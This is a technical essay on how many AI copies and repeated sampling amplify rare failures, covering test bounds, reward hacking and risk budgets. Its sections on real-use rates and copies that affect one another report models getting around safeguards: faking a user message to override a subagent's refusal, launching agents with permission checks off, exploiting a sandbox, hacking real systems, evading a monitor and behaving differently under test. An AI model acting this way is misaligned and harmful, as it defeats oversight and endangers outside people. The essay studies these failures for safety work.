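|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 214 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
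| 5 | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 1 in 10 million |

Separate draws become the safest choice once a disaster takes only five failures. When a disaster takes a thousand failures, drawing once per group is a thousand times more dangerous than a single shared draw, because it creates a thousand chances for a company-sized failure.

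If N copies each have a risk of r, the chance of m or more failures is at most N·r/m, however the draws depend on one another. Otherwise the expected number of failures would exceed N·r. The chance comes closest to this limit when copies fail together in groups of exactly m. A designer who knows the risk of each copy but not what the copies share should plan for that case.

The risk is worse when the harm requires several copies to act together. The limit of (1/q)^k for separate quantilizers assumes independent draws, so it doesn't hold when copies share a draw. Suppose twenty trading agents each have a 50% chance of selling on a given morning, and the market crashes if they all sell. Twenty careful people deciding separately would cause a crash about once in a million mornings. Twenty copies acting on one draw from γ would cause one about every other morning, even though no quantilizing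 is involved and each copy, looked at alone, behaves exactly like a careful person.

Developers can easily create shared draws by accident. If they turn off the randomness in a language model, copies with the same instructions tend to give the same answer. A company may also store one answer and reuse it, or have one agent write the plan for all the others.

Copies share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, even when they draw separately. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has produced weights with a per-draw risk of one in 100,000, and otherwise the risk is zero. The average risk is again one in ten million, but the chance that at least one of a million copies fails is 1% instead of 9.5%. If the weights do carry the risk, about ten copies fail.

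### What a clean test can certify

Testing often misses risks this small, even when it is done correctly. Suppose a tester makes N independent draws and none is harmful. If the per-draw risk is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3/N.

If an agent passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300 failures among a million deployed copies. The agent in the example would pass all 10,000 tests 99.9% of the time. An agent with 100 times its risk would still pass them all 90% of the time, and would then fail about ten times in a deployment of a million copies.

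Even a test as large as the deployment can't show that a failure is unlikely. After a million draws without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per draw is 3 in a million. At that risk, a million copies drawing once each have a 95% chance of at least one failure. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure is below 1%, the test has to be about 300 times as large as the deployment.

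These are upper limits, and a best guess would be lower. If a tester initially considered every risk between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after a clean test they would expect a 50% chance of at least one failure in a deployment of the same size, and a 99% chance in one 100 times as large. That initial assumption is too pessimistic for most systems, but a more optimistic one has to come from something other than the test. In the example with the weights, 10,000 clean tests lower the chance that the weights are bad from 1% to 0.9%.

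Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 discusses behaviours so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and calls this an inherent limitation of testing behaviour. In one example from the same document, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) to read files it should not have had access to. This happened in one of thousands of trials. If "thousands" means 3,000 and the true rate is one in 3,000, a tester who ran 300 trials would have missed the behaviour about nine times out of ten.

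The 3/N limit also assumes that the tests are a representative sample of the agent's behaviour in use. A model that can detect a test may behave better in it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task built to tempt models into cheating and added a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57% to 53%. This is a quick result from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If testing lowered the rate of a rare failure by the same factor of five, N clean tests would support a limit of about 15/N instead of 3/N.

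Nobody knows the right factor for serious failures. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that reviewers who examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

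### Forecasting from the worst queries

A test that produces no bad responses can still provide information about how likely they are. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of checking whether one response to it was bad. Two queries that have never produced a bad response may have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and a developer would want to know which query is riskier.

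Most of the danger usually comes from the few worst queries, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones than the test did. To predict how much worse, the researchers take the ten test queries with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line to these ten queries and extend it to the size of the deployment.

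If p is the probability that the worst query produces the behaviour, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in a hundred produces the behaviour once in 10^8 responses, and the worst in a thousand once in 10^4. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and it halves again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore once in 10^2 responses for the worst query in 10,000, and once in ten for the worst in 100,000. A developer could thus use a thousand test queries, none of which produced a bad response in ordinary testing, to predict that some query will fail routinely in use.

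Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, mostly because of large misses on very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries. Underestimates are the worse error for safety because they make the risk look smaller than it is.

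They also forecast the total risk for up to 500,000 queries, meaning the chance of at least one bad response when each query gets a single response. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The total risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad response, a developer who examines any one of them will find it practically harmless, but the chance of at least one bad response is 99.3%.

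Another experiment is closer to the case of many copies. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, forecasts of that answer's highest probability in the larger set were off by 14 percentage points on average. Such forecasts are useful, though answers to multiple-choice questions may be weak evidence of what an agent does.

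The method requires test queries from the same distribution as the real ones, and its forecasts are sensitive to which ten queries are the worst. The largest deployments in the study were also tiny by commercial standards. More fundamentally, a line through the ten worst queries can only extend a trend they already show, so it cannot predict failures that occur only in situations unlike anything in the test.

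### Rates from real use

Developers can also monitor their models in use, as Anthropic does with its internal traffic. Its system card reports rates per completion, meaning per response from the model. Fable 5.1 worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a subagent (a helper it had launched) refused to post a code review without the user's own instruction, so Fable 5.1 launched another and faked a message from the user. In fewer than 0.001% of completions, the model prepared to launch agents with their permission checks switched off.

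A million copies that each produce 1,000 completions a day produce a billion in total. If the internal rates carried over, there could be up to 100,000 workarounds a day and up to 10,000 attempts to launch unchecked agents. These are ceilings because Anthropic reports only upper bounds on the rates. The internal events were also mild. They served the user's task, and a separate safeguard blocked several of them. But even a rate that sounds negligible for one response can produce enough events to occupy a large team of investigators.

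Monitoring so far has mostly found no severe failures. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. If there were 20 million sessions, the 3/N rule puts the upper limit on the rate of the most severe failures at about one in 6.7 million sessions, so a billion sessions could still include 150 of them. This limit assumes that the monitor catches every such failure.

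That assumption is doubtful. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on the incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its environment was simulated.

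The same incidents show that an average rate can be a misleading measure of risk. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or one transcript in 69 million. But six of those runs came from about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which the model might have reached the internet, a rate of one in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

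Going by the overall average, a million copies doing a typical mixture of tasks would have about a 1.5% chance of one such incident, but a million copies in the same misconfigured exercise might produce 800,000 incidents. The copies draw separately in both cases, but in the second they all face the same situation, which is enough to make them fail together. Four of the seven real runs were of one exercise, and all four attacked the same company, whose name matched that of the fictional target.

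Anthropic hadn't found this in its tests before release because none of them combined mixed signals about whether the situation was simulated or real with a task that had no permitted solution. Extrapolating from ordinary test queries probably wouldn't have revealed it either.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar cluster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.01% from internal monitoring, because a run can contain many completions. With 1,000 completions per run, a rate of 0.01% would produce at least one workaround in about 10% of runs. The severity of the actions is a more worrying difference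 from the internal monitoring results than their frequency.

### Copies that affect one another

Shared draws and shared situations change how failures cluster, but not each copy's average risk. When copies can influence each other, that average changes too.

Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average, because other copies imitate it or build on its results. R can't be measured by testing single copies. As long as R is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − R) times the number of failures that start independently, which is twice as many at R = 0.5 and ten times as many at R = 0.9. Once R reaches 1, failures can keep spreading until no copies are left to affect.

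There are early signs that agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in the UK institute's exercise, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. The testers' 43 runs were therefore not independent draws. In a case OpenAI presented, an agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack.

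Quantilizing doesn't prevent this. It limits the agent's risk to 1/q times γ's risk in the agent's current situation, which now includes what other copies have done. Careful people are more likely to break a rule when all their colleagues are breaking it, and so is a good imitation of them.

Agents can also make each other less safe even when none of them does anything unusual. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

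With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17.

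A developer can't estimate a team's rate by applying a standard correction to a single agent's rate, because the correction needed differs between models and, for the same model, between tasks.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it once they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points.

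This is a correlation. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which might have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Running more copies of a model can make the product less safe if each copy relies on the others to check it. Suppose one agent working alone checks the finished product 90% of the time. If nine agents each checked independently at that rate, all nine would skip the check once in a billion runs. But if each of the nine checks only 5% of the time because it assumes another agent will do it, the team skips the check 63% of the time, compared with 10% for the single agent.

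The study covers only Claude models, and it measures how teams handle a forced trade-off rather than how often they cause a rare disaster. The gap in rare failures could be much smaller or larger. To measure it, a developer would have to test whole teams, and each team run would count as one draw under the 3/N rule. Showing that a nine-agent team has a risk below one in a million would take three million team runs without a failure, or 27 million individual agent runs.

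## What have experiments found as the number of draws rises?

Extra draws can help or harm depending on where the bad options rank, and only experiments can show where they rank in real systems. Nearly all the experiments use best-of-n with language models, since Carey's work on quantilizers varied q and used only single draws.

These experiments mostly measure the quality of answers, such as how many maths problems a model gets right. Wrong answers are common and harmless there, so the results apply to rare catastrophic harm only by analogy. An average can also hide such harm. Choosing the best of 1,000 draws can make a one-in-a-million option a thousand times as likely to be picked, but it would still be picked only once in a thousand times, and average quality would barely change.

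### The rise and fall of true reward

To plot quality against the number of draws, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of answers, and asking people is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained proxy models on the gold model's preferences, then ran best-of-n on a proxy while tracking the gold score. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call reward hacking.

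The fitted curve for the gain in gold score is d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and a and b are constants for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and reaches zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-n, the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the gain falls slowly after its peak. If the gain peaked at n = 100, it would reach zero at about five million draws, if the curve holds that far.

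### How many times can the curve turn?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for a general rule about the shape of the curve. They treat true reward as a function of an option's rank u by proxy score. They then consider selection rules that shift probability steadily towards higher ranks as a parameter grows, as best-of-n does when n grows. Their theorem is that expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This leaves four cases:

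- True reward rises throughout.
- True reward rises and then falls, which is reward hacking.
- True reward falls and then rises, which they call "reward grokking".
- True reward falls from the first extra draw.

One of their examples can be worked by hand. Let the true reward at rank u be proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its highest value is 1. It rises until rank 0.92 and then drops to zero at the very top, where the proxy is most misleading. Averaging over the density of best-of-n gives an expected true reward proportional to

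n/((n + 12)(n + 13)).

This value is 0.19 for a single draw and peaks at 0.68 for 12 or 13 draws. It falls to 0.27 by 100 draws and to 0.03 by 1,000. Taking more than 156 draws gives a worse result than taking one.

The theorem as printed is too broad, because its only condition on the true reward is that it stays within fixed limits. Suppose the true reward has a slope of u(1 + 7.5 ln u + (22/3)(ln u)²) at rank u. The rate at which its expected value changes with n then works out to

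(n − 2)(n − 9)/(n + 2)⁴,

so true reward rises until n = 2, falls until n = 9 and rises again afterwards. The conclusion does hold when the true reward turns at most once along the ranking, since Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem, which Khalaf and colleagues use in their proof, implies that best-of-n never adds turns. But a developer seldom knows the true reward at every rank, and so can't be sure that a curve that has started to fall will keep falling.

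In the first of two tests of the idea, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. They built a proxy that agreed with those scores except at the top, where it reversed them. As the number of draws increased, the true reward rose and then fell.

The second test, which followed Gao's design, was more realistic. It used a dataset in which a small language model had written 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained even smaller proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's preferences. In some runs, they added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between people. Reward hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data, but it also appeared without noise. With some proxies, true reward fell from the first extra draw. In a few runs, it fell or stayed flat over a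 long range of n and then rose suddenly. The researchers left explaining this rise to future work.

### A race between the highest scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains how a proxy that helps with few draws can do harm with many. It studies problems with checkable answers, which best-of-n gets right only if the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones. The result depends largely on the two groups' average scores when there are few draws, but as draws increase it comes to depend on their extreme scores, which are higher in the group whose scores are more spread out.

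Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers follow one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The chance that a draw lands more than z standard deviations above its mean shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). The highest of n draws lies about where this chance equals 1/n, which gives z = √(2 ln n). The two highest scores are therefore level when

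μc + σc·√(2 ln n) = μw + σw·√(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives what they call the turnover:

n* = exp((μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²)).

The formula applies when correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers have the wider spread. For a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.16) = 3.125, and n* is about 23. n* rises steeply as the spread gap shrinks, to about 260 at a gap of 0.3 and about 270,000 at a gap of 0.2.

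The same quantities produce the four cases that Khalaf and colleagues list. The means determine whether a second draw helps. As the number of draws grows, the result depends on the spreads, unless they are equal, in which case the group with the higher mean also wins after many draws.

The turnover approximates the point where the highest scores become equal, so it isn't exactly the best number of draws. In simulations, Yano and colleagues found that it agreed well with the peak in accuracy, but a small turnover can overshoot that peak. The table shows a case in which half of all answers are correct, correct scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect scores have a mean of 0.

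| Draws (n) | Accuracy if incorrect scores have a spread of 1.4 | Accuracy if incorrect scores have a spread of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 67% | 81% |
| 23 | 65% | 88% |
| 100 | 57% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 97% |

In the middle column, accuracy peaks at around eight draws, well before the turnover at 23. At 100 draws, it is still above its starting level. The two selectors look broadly similar at first, so a tester who stopped at eight draws would approve both.

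The formula also ignores how common each kind of answer is. This matters little for ordinary wrong answers, and Yano and colleagues found that correcting for it changed accuracy very little. But it matters a great deal when harmful plans are rare, because one has to appear among the draws before it can be selected.

### Losses that an average hides

Real reward models often give correct answers a higher mean score but incorrect answers a wider spread of scores, the combination that leads to reward hacking. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score a dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from mathematics and programming benchmarks. In their analysis of individual cases, correct answers had the higher mean score 89% of the time, and 71% of cases had the full combination.

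If the scores followed bell curves exactly, accuracy would eventually collapse in all of that 71%. Yet with each of the four reward models reported in detail, accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 draws. On many problems, accuracy probably peaks beyond that number, and real scores fit a bell curve only roughly. Gains on some problems also hide losses on others in the overall figure. With the largest of three Skywork reward models, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at 32 draws to 39.5% at 8,192, but on the problems where reward hacking occurred, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

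Part of this fall occurs because the researchers chose the problems in that group for the damage that more draws did. At 8,192 draws, each trial also uses a large part of the 10,000 stored responses, so a few top-scored responses largely decide the result for a problem. Even so, a developer who watched only the overall average would see steady improvement and miss that some users were getting worse answers.

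### Stopping early

Yano and colleagues turn their formula into a rule for when to stop drawing. After each draw, the software fits two bell curves to the scores so far. It assumes the curve with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. If the other curve is wider, it estimates n* and stops after that many draws, with a minimum of 32. The rule needs no labels, and fitting the curves takes very little compute.

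The table compares the rule with using the whole budget of 8,192 draws. The last three accuracy columns cover only the problems where reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | All problems, whole budget | All problems, early stopping | Hacked problems, 32 draws | Hacked problems, whole budget | Hacked problems, early stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
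| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

Early stopping saves between a fifth and a third of the computation with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it prevents less than half of the fall on the hacked problems. Always stopping at 32 draws would have protected those problems better, but it would have lowered accuracy over all problems by about three to six percentage points.

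The rule can also backfire if incorrect answers have the higher mean, because it then treats them as the correct ones and may stop just before accuracy recovers. This was possible in 1.4% of cases. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two means would reduce that to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of cases where stopping should help from 71% to 57%.

This method would not detect a rare harm, because fitting two bell curves cannot identify a third group that makes up one draw in 10,000. By the time a plan from that group appears at the top of the ranking, it is too late to stop.

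### Tuning the number of draws, or making it random

A developer who knows the true reward of some sample answers can look for the peak directly. Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure, HedgeTune, that converts the proxy scores of the sample into ranks and finds the n at which further draws stop helping. If r(u) is the true reward at rank u, this is the n that solves

∫ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0, taken from 0 to 1.

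In the worked example, the procedure found the peak exactly. It requires a sample of true rewards, which the developer has to get from people, a stronger model, or a slower and better reward model. The developer has to collect this sample only once, but the result applies only to similar requests.

Relying on a sample is also a weakness when harm is rare. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 12,600 plans has a 28% chance of containing no harmful plans. In that case, n would be tuned without accounting for the harm.

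Soft selection draws n options and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ·score), where λ is tuned. At λ = 0 the pick is random, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n. In the Reddit test, when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of summaries, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more expected reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. With the trained proxies, it reached the peak of the best-of-n curve and then stayed nearly level. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best λ was zero.

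Soft selection has a safety advantage that doesn't show up in average quality. If scores are ranks between 0 and 1, each draw has a weight between 1 and e^λ, so soft selection multiplies an option's probability under γ by at most e^λ, however many options it draws, while best-of-n has no such limit. With λ = 5 and a very large number of draws, the top-ranked option becomes only about five times as likely as under γ. But λ is harder to tune than n, because soft selection has no simple formula for its density and the theorem doesn't guarantee a single peak.

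Their other proposal, Best-of-Poisson, makes the number of draws random. The selector takes one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra draws with mean μ, and keeps the best. When scores are spread evenly, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for a given average proxy score. A developer can therefore imitate the result of training with a KL penalty, and try different penalty strengths, without training anything.

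Randomizing the number of draws does not stop reward hacking. In tests, true reward rose and then fell as the average number of draws increased, much as it did for best-of-n, so μ needs tuning too. The density at rank u is (1 + μu)·e^(μ(u−1)), which reaches 1 + μ at the top. This maximum multiplier equals the average number of draws, as it does for a fixed n, so randomizing adds no protection against rare disasters. *From Curiosity to Caution* also notes that the method improves little on best-of-n, probably because best-of-n already stays close to the base model in KL divergence.

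### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Reward models tend to misjudge answers unlike those they were trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* adjusts the ranking to account for this and keeps the number of draws the same. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so the selector uses its error as a measure of unfamiliarity and subtracts a multiple of it from the score.

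The researchers tested this with a small Llama model and up to 512 draws. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, then also tested it on harder competition maths (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy at 512 draws.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
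|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

These improvements are large given how little the method requires. Training the predictor takes prompts and the model's own answers but no labels, and measuring unfamiliarity takes about as much compute as scoring an answer again with the reward model. In the table, accuracy on GSM8K falls 1.5 points from its peak, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it describes accuracy as improving steadily with more draws.

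The last column shows that on the two harder benchmarks, selection worked best without the reward model, by picking the most familiar answer. The reward model was so unreliable on those benchmarks that using it at all made the results worse.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompts ask for the final answer in a fixed form, most typical answers comply, and the penalty lowers the ranking of those that don't. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required last line at or near the top of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. This correction is useful, but a few lines of code could also check the format.

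The results depended on the predictor's design. The best accuracy at 512 draws was about 75% when the predictor learned to match random features, compared with 81% when it learned to match the reward model's own. Larger predictors that matched the features more closely did slightly worse than simple ones, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

A penalty like this should help against harmful plans that look strange, but not against those that look ordinary. The multiplier also stays at n, because the selector still keeps only the top-ranked draw. A developer can combine the penalty with any of the other remedies.

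### Letting the winners vote

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the result of best-of-n is itself random. On one maths question, a single draw was right 30% of the time, and best-of-n was right less than 80% of the time even with very large n. Best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success on about 175 of 500 maths questions. Often, best-of-n was more likely to select the correct answer than any other answer, but did not select it reliably.

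The method generates N answers, then forms thousands of small groups, each by sampling m of those answers with replacement. It keeps the highest-scoring answer in each group and returns the final answer that wins the most groups. If the correct answer would win 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20%, ordinary selection is right 40% of the time, whereas a large enough vote is almost always right. But if a wrong answer is the most likely winner, a large enough vote will almost always choose it.

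With 128 draws, voting beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. On the MATH500 benchmark, voting raised accuracy from 64.0% to 70.0% in one combination and from 51.6% to 62.9% in another. In the second, choosing the most common answer got 60.7% and weighting the count by reward got 62.9%, so most of that improvement came from voting of any kind. Voting adds negligible computation.

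The groups have to be small, because if the group size m equals N, the top-scored answer appears in about 63% of the groups and is chosen in each of them, so the vote gives the same result as best-of-n. Setting m to the square root of N worked nearly as well as the best value tested.

Voting is also attractive for rare harm, because a rare answer can't win on one inflated score when another answer has broad support. Suppose a harmful answer appears once in 128 draws and has the highest score. Best-of-128 will pick it. In a vote with groups of 11, it appears in only about 8% of the groups, so it loses to any answer that wins a larger share of them.

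This works only when many draws lead to the same short answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Fifty draws of a business plan would give fifty different plans, so there would be no most common plan to choose. A developer could sort the plans into types and choose from the most common type, but a harmful plan might then be selected because most plans of its type are harmless. Rakhsha and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with a definite final answer.

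### When more draws keep helping

Repeated sampling is still worthwhile when the selector is good. If 1% of a model's answers are correct, a selector that always recognises a correct answer has a 72% chance of finding one among 128 draws, and is almost certain to find one among 1,000. The chance of failure is (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of draws, so it shrinks exponentially as n grows.

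Yano and colleagues compared real reward models with such a perfect selector on the same stored responses. The perfect selector improved rapidly with n, while the real ones improved more slowly, levelled off or got worse, and the gap often widened as n grew. They also proved that even an imperfect selector that eventually picks correct answers as n grows improves far more slowly than a perfect one. When scores follow bell curves, the imperfect selector's failure rate falls roughly as a power of n.

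Rakhsha and colleagues found the same dependence across questions. They sorted maths questions by how often the language model was right and how often the reward model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Reducing the number of draws from 128 to a smaller m hurt performance most on questions where the language model was usually wrong but the reward model was accurate.

Average accuracy of this kind isn't enough to prevent harm, since a selector could rank a harmless plan above a harmful one in 99% of comparisons and still give its highest scores to a few harmful plans.

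## How can redraws and total risk be limited?

A developer who can't be sure where harmful plans rank can still limit how much selection takes place. One way is to set an acceptable level of total risk over the system's lifetime and calculate q from it.

### Working back from a total

Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of any harm. If people act on k draws from a q-quantilizer and harm is additive, that chance is at most kε/q. It stays within δ as long as

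q ≥ kε/δ.

Suppose the base risk ε is one in a billion, people will use the system a million times, and the developer accepts a total risk of 1%. Then q must be at least 0.1. With q = 0.01, the total risk could reach 10%.

If a selector keeps the best of n draws at every use, the multiplier is n/q, so q must be at least nkε/δ. For a user with a fixed standard, 1/α replaces n. The table uses the same base risk and the same 1% limit.

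| Uses (k) | Smallest q if people act on every draw | Average rank of the pick | Smallest q if they keep the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.99995 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.5 | none |
| 100,000,000 | none | – | none |

The third column shows the loss in usefulness. Going from 100,000 uses to a million reduces usefulness only a little, but the next tenfold increase leaves no room for selection. Once kε exceeds δ, even draws straight from γ may break the limit, and the bound can't guarantee that any amount of selection will stay within it. Harm might still never occur, but the developer would need some other reason to expect that, such as evidence that harmful plans rank low.

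The multipliers can differ between decisions, as long as their sum over all uses is at most δ/ε, which is 10 million here. The plan a q-quantilizer chooses has an average rank of 1 − q/2, or 1 − 1/(2M) for a multiplier of M. If a decision's value is its importance w times the rank of the chosen plan, increasing M slightly raises the expected value by w/(2M²) per unit of M. Total expected value under the limit is highest when this gain is the same for every decision, so M should be proportional to the square root of w. For example, a decision that is 100 times as important should get a multiplier ten times as large.

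These methods all require knowing the base risk, ε. By the 3/N rule, a tester would need three billion harmless draws from γ to be 95% confident that ε is below one in a billion. Adding up the risks of individual actions also doesn't work when the harm comes from a combination of actions, so the developer has to quantilize whole plans instead.

### Each act, or the whole series?

A budget like this limits a series of acts as a whole, whereas many safety rules limit each act separately, for example by forbidding any plan with a risk above 0.01%. Ten thousand draws from the running example's quantilizer would each satisfy that rule, but the overall chance of harm would be 63%.

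Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used the same problem against moral theories that forbid some kinds of act whatever the benefits, and philosophers have argued about it since. Such theories need a rule for acts that might or might not be of the forbidden kind. A natural rule is to permit an act if the chance of a violation is below some threshold.

*Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) retells their example, in which two skiers are coming down a mountain. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only a sniper can stop them. The sniper's moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and the skiers may not know what they are doing. Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier, considered alone, is within the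 threshold, but shooting both exceeds it because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%.

The puzzle gets worse if the sniper can hit both skiers with one bullet. If the threshold applies to each act separately, the sniper is allowed to kill them with two bullets but not with one, even though the same people die.

One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole series, so that the first shot uses most of the permitted risk and the second is no longer permissible. Huemer (2010) objects in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that this would forbid almost any criminal justice system. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was below a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly punish at least one innocent person over millions of trials.

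Huemer also asks whose acts should count toward the total risk. If everyone's do, each conviction anywhere raises the standard of proof for the next jury. If only a jury's own acts count, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need 99% certainty to convict again, while another jury needs only 95%.

These objections are strong against an absolute moral rule but much weaker against a developer's budget. A developer can raise q, switch to γ or stop when the allowance runs out, but a country can't close its courts. Making one copy's q depend on what the other copies have already done would be odd as a moral principle, but it's ordinary bookkeeping for a company.

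A different reply limits the risk to each person. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) argues that a threshold avoids the dilemma if the constraint is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly shot, so the sniper may shoot both.

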